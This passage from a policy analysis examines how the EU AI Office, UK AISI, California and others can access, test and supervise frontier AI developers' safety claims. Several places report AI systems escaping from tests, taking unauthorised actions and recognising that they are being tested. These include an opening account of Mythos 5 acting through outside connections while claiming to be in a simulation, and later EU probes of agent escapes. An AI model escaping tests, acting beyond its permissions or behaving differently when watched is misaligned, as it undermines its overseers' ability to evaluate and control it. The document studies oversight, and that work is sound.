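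The incident was one of those that led Anthropic to raise its own risk rating in August. It also provided evidence that planned tests had not provided, because Mythos 5 was acting in an environment connected to the outside world. A sealed network would have protected the maintainer, but it would also have made Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation true and its behaviour much easier to excuse. AISI now wants to allow only the connections that a test needs, and to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

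## Who has the power and the access to run these tests

Which tests a supervisor can run depends a great deal on where it is. AISI can test an AI system only if the developer agrees. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) points out that Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before release. AISI had no legal power to insist. A developer that offers its system in the European Union can't lawfully refuse a similar request for access from the European Commission, the EU's executive.

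### What EU law allows

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, against developers of general-purpose AI. It does this through its AI Office. Under Article 91, the Commission may demand the documents a developer has to keep and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying.

Under Article 92, the AI Office may test an AI system, or appoint independent experts to test it, when the office can't tell from the documents whether the developer is complying or when it is investigating a systemic risk. A systemic risk is one that is specific to the most capable systems and could seriously affect public health, safety or society as a whole. Under Article 93, the Commission may then ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict access to the system, or withdraw or recall it. Fines can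 reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

When it evaluates a system under *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can ask for the source code, the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the computers the system runs on. It can also ask for as much access as the developer's employees have, and for permission to inspect and change the system's internal state during use. Evaluators would need this kind of access to suppress the internal patterns linked to recognising a test, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a system off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence of a breach.

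The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the developer could learn the test questions from the logs and prepare its next system for them. But the same logs might provide the first sign that a system had escaped from a test. AISI took three days to notice the unauthorised actions in its own tests in July, so an evaluator that has the developer's logs switched off needs its own live monitoring.

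The most useful material for the risk model is in the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). The code is a voluntary way of complying with the Act, and its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Developers that follow its safety chapter send the AI Office a report on each of their most capable systems. In it, they must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. If the AI Office has these conditions in advance, it can check later whether they have occurred.

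The report must also include the developer's risk modelling results, its risk estimates and all relevant test results. The AI Office gets the report unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. The developer must update the report when something undermines the justification, such as a serious incident or a near miss, and must record what changed and why.

With each test, the developer includes at least five randomly chosen transcripts of the AI system's inputs and outputs. Five are enough to show what a test was like, but if 10 percent of the transcripts have a problem, there is a 59 percent chance that none of the five will show it. The AI Office can and should ask for more, because it would need 29 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one transcript with the problem.

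The table compares these powers with the tests described so far.

| Test | What the EU rules provide | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing predictions with outcomes | Incident reports, and other records on request | No fixed way of counting incidents |
| Giving several firms the same case | A general power to ask for information about compliance | No express power to make a firm rate an imaginary system |
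| Running the supervisor's own risk model | The developers' estimates and test results, as inputs | Staff and data |
| Inspecting the firm | Documents on request | Articles 91 to 93 don't mention visits or staff interviews |
| Reviewing the safety argument | A full report from developers that follow the code | Developers largely decide how much justification is enough |
| Testing the AI system | Access up to the level of the developer's employees | The AI Office needs somewhere secure to test |

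The gap in inspection powers may be narrower than it looks. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office can visit premises and interview people when it investigates certain finished products, including those a developer builds on its own AI. An inspector investigating a chatbot might therefore be able to interview the staff who wrote the risk model for the AI behind it, but the AI Office has not yet tried this. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the developers.

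Timing is a bigger problem, because the code doesn't require developers to send the AI Office the report until the day the system goes on the market. A developer acting in good faith can send the full version up to 15 business days later. Unless the AI Office steps in earlier, it will review the argument for a system that people are already using.

Martino Lena worries instead that developers present value judgements as technical methods. When OpenAI tests what GPT-6 Astra can do and the system refuses a task, the company assumes Astra could have done the task and counts the refusal as a success. This is a cautious choice, but nothing obliges other developers to make it. Suppose a system completes 20 of 100 dangerous tasks, refuses 50 and fails 30. A developer that counts refusals as successes would report a score of 70 percent, while one that counts them as failures would report 20 percent.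 Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish a list of such choices and have every developer state which option it took on each. The AI Office could then see whether a firm's choices all make its system look safer, which is one of the few signs that the firm is deliberately slanting its results. It would still have to decide which choices were acceptable.

### How the Commission has used its powers

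As of early December 2026, no authority was publicly known to have formally tested a developer's safety case. AISI and CAISI had tested many AI systems but had no power to make a developer change anything. The Commission had that power but had so far only asked questions.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August, in letters headed "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq reports that some of the most advanced developers had to answer questions about security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. More than 30 companies received a separate set of questions about copyright and training data.

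The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in October about the AI systems that had escaped from tests, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. On 6 November it sent more specific questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A supervisor that relies on developers' reports will miss incidents the developers haven't noticed.

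OpenAI and Anthropic had both replied by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December.

It is uncertain whether the Act covers these incidents, a question that Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised in October. The Act's definition of general-purpose AI excludes systems that a company uses only for research and development before they reach the market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that specialists therefore doubt the Act applies, while a Commission official thinks it can if a system breaks out of a test and affects the EU market. KultureGeek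 points to another argument for the Commission's side, which is that the Act requires developers of the riskiest systems to assess and reduce the risks from developing them as well as from selling them.

The answer matters beyond these incidents. Six of the eight pathways in Anthropic's August risk model involve the company's own research, code and computers, and one of the two AI systems it covered was unreleased. If the sceptics are right, the Commission's powers are weakest where most of these pathways lie.

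The Commission also has to be able to carry out the tests it may order. In September it was still building secure environments for examining the most advanced systems, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It can call on a scientific panel of 60 experts and appoint panel members as evaluators without a separate selection process.

### American states and the federal government

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks and, for each new frontier system, a report summarising their risk assessments. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. They must also send it summaries of the risks from using AI systems inside the company, the area where the EU's powers are in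 doubt. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, such as making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the idea behind SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. So far, the law's provisions for verification are the weaker part. It doesn't give a state agency the right to run its own tests on an AI system, and it doesn't require an outside audit. Officials can compare a company's framework with the incidents it reports, which may expose poor execution. They can also review its safety argument, but often only in summary. A summary can be true and still leave out what matters, as Anthropic's public statement about its research speed did.

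Developers may also remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish under SB 53. They have to describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. So an investigator could later compare the two versions, as METR did for Anthropic.

SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets up an office to assess large developers from 2027. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers, so its staff will have colleagues who examine risk models, although that doesn't give them a bank examiner's powers. Singer and colleagues think California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

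The federal government asks developers to voluntarily submit their most powerful AI systems 30 days before release. The White House has discussed the details of this framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but doesn't plan to publish them. A Semafor columnist argues that there is little to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify an AI system as safe. The columnist sees the framework's real purpose as giving the government early knowledge of what new systems can do in cyberattack and defence, which it would want to keep secret.

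There is good reason to keep test questions secret, since a developer could train its system on them. That reason doesn't apply to the general method, the pass mark or how often the tests miss a known fault. Without that information, nobody outside the government can tell how much a pass should reassure them.

Thirty days should be long enough for most tests like AISI's, but not for reviews like those of DeepMind's safety case and Anthropic's company data, which each took more than two months. A federal evaluator could probably learn a good deal about an AI system in 30 days, but much less about the developer's reasons for calling it safe.

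### Britain

Britain's AISI is one of the most experienced government testers, but it has no statutory power. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights pointed this out in September 2026 in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, adding that British regulators can neither test AI systems before release nor prevent a release that poses unacceptable risks.

In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for Growth*, which identifies ten gaps in British safeguards. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* lists them all. Several would prevent a supervisor from running the tests described here. British law gives no one a right of access to AI systems and doesn't require independent verification of developers' safety claims. Developers don't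 have to produce a safety assessment before releasing a high-risk system, so there may be no argument to review. They don't have to report incidents or near misses either, so a supervisor has little data on how often these happen. Staff who report faults have too little protection.

Britain also hasn't defined which harms are unacceptable or set thresholds for risk, so reviewers would have to choose their own, as DeepMind's reviewers did. The other gaps the committee found concern what happens after someone finds a danger. They are weak controls on training, testing and internal use, no power to stop unsafe development or release, too few safeguards for systems that can't be recalled once copied, and inadequate liability rules.

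The committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could require independent verification, pause risky training or tests, block releases and suspend services. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, and AISI would supply technical evidence. Keeping AISI separate would let the regulator examine AISI's tests, which seems sensible after the incident in July. But developers may share less with AISI once its findings can lead to a ban.

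Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs in November that he wanted countries to agree that independent experts can check how developers manage their risks. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* reports that he plans to raise AI safety when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. The Commons committee warned ministers not to delay protections at home while they seek such an agreement.

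### A private reviewer's access and a bank examiner's

METR has seen more of Anthropic's reasoning than any supervisor is known to have seen, but on terms that the company could set.

| | METR's October review | METR's November reports | EU evaluation | US national bank examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the firm refuse? | Yes | Yes | Not lawfully | Not lawfully |
| What does the examiner see? | One internal report | Company data and about 15 interviews, with some topics excluded | What the Commission specifies, up to employee-level access | All of the bank's affairs, with officers questioned under oath if necessary |
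| Who decides what becomes public? | Anthropic could veto or redact | Important evidence redacted | The Commission, which must protect business secrets | The government agency, which normally publishes nothing |
| Can the examiner require changes? | No | No | The Commission can | The agency can |

Anthropic didn't use its veto in October, but vetoes still affect what people can learn from a series of reviews. Suppose reviewers complete ten, four of them unfavourable, and developers block half of the unfavourable ones. The public then sees eight reviews, two of them unfavourable, so a 40 percent failure rate looks like 25 percent. Readers could correct for this if they knew how many reviews had taken place. A law requiring developers to disclose every review they commissioned, including the blocked ones, would remove much of the problem with little added burden.

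The November redactions did more direct damage, because outsiders can't settle the dispute over METR's speedup estimate without the missing evidence. A supervisor with the unredacted version could at least check whether that evidence supports METR's conclusion. Bank examiners work with evidence the public never sees, but the secrecy is less of a problem because examiners can act on the evidence themselves. The public then has to trust the examiner, who may be wrong or, like JPMorgan's supervisor, may not follow up on a warning.

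Anthropic may be moving towards giving outside evaluators deeper access. Shortly after AISI went without early access to Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. They would see changes as staff made them, which a reviewer who visits once a year can't do. But the commitment is voluntary, so the evaluators would have no legal right to stay if Anthropic withdrew it.

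### Public supervisors, private auditors or neither

*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, which Wills wrote for the research organisation GovAI, argues for continuous public supervision, though it gives a personal view. A law would bar companies from certain activities, such as training an AI system with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submitted to supervision. At first the supervisor would mostly gather information and spread good practice. If it found a serious risk, it could delay a release, require changes or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence. Wills thinks this suits a field where nobody yet knows enough to write detailed rules. METR's changes of mind during its review of Anthropic's data give this view some support.

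Others would have private firms do the examining. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these firms, and a firm that did poor work could lose its licence. The firms could pay market salaries and would have a reason to invent better tests. The Commons committee's proposal also leaves room for private auditors, because its regulator could require independent verification but would not necessarily carry it out.

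Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, rejects licensing altogether. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay by Howard, argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, like computing, so nobody can guarantee that people will use it safely. It also argues that a body with the power to decide who may develop AI would concentrate power in a few companies and the state. Howard would regulate harmful uses and leave development open.

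A supervisor's ability to cope with such a general technology depends mostly on how many systems it has to cover. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU code's *Safety & Security Chapter* assumed that about 5 to 15 developers would fall under its strictest rules, but warned that the Act's computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of AI systems. They also wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and the whole team working on the Act to 200.

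The number of staff a regulator needs depends heavily on the threshold for which systems it reviews. As a rough calculation, suppose ten developers each release four major systems a year, and each safety case takes four person-months to review, as DeepMind's did. Those 40 reviews would occupy about 13 people full-time, which a unit of 100 could manage along with its other tests. If the threshold covered 400 systems, the reviews alone would need about 133 people. Wills would avoid this by limiting supervision to the most capable systems and the most serious risks, and leaving ordinary uses to other regulators.

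That answers Howard's point about generality, but not the one about power. A supervisor that decides when a handful of companies may release their most important products could favour one of them, or threaten delays to get something unrelated to safety. Wills accepts that supervisors may use their discretion arbitrarily. The EU gives developers some protection, including at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before a fine. Legislators could also separate the right to examine from the right to license. A supervisor with only the right to examine could run nearly all of these tests and publish what it found, but it could not stop a dangerous release. The choice between the two arrangements therefore depends on whether one fears the developers or the government more.

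Governments can recruit experts more easily than people often assume. The experts behind the EU code point to AISI, which hired specialists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by using its own headhunters, paying much more than government usually does and hiring faster. Wills adds that a supervisor can offer staff real decision-making authority. Funding has been uneven. Britain gave AISI's forerunner an initial £100 million in 2023, while the US Congress allowed up to $10 million in 2024 for the body that became CAISI.

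Hiring examiners from the industry also makes capture more likely, meaning that they come to see things as the firms do. Even the people who write about supervision come from a small pool. After working on *Trust but Verify*, one writer joined Anthropic, another joined the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53, and an adviser joined OpenAI.

Private auditors may be more exposed to capture, because a client that dislikes the result can hire someone else. A regulator could reduce this pressure by choosing the auditor itself, billing the developer for the audit, and planting faults to test whether the auditor finds them. When the Commission picks outside experts, it has to consider whether they share owners or staff with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with any developer in at least the past 12 months. The regulation lets the Commission weigh such contracts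 against an expert's skill. Treating them as disqualifying would rule out many of the most experienced people.

Private reviewers have been quicker so far. METR published its findings a week after its eleven-week review of Anthropic ended, whereas the Commission had powers for four months with no known evaluation. Part of that delay comes from setting up a new system. A supervisor with permanent staff at a developer would not have to begin each review by requesting documents and learning how the company works. It would also hold some of the most valuable secrets in the industry, and Wills acknowledges that this would make it a target for hackers.
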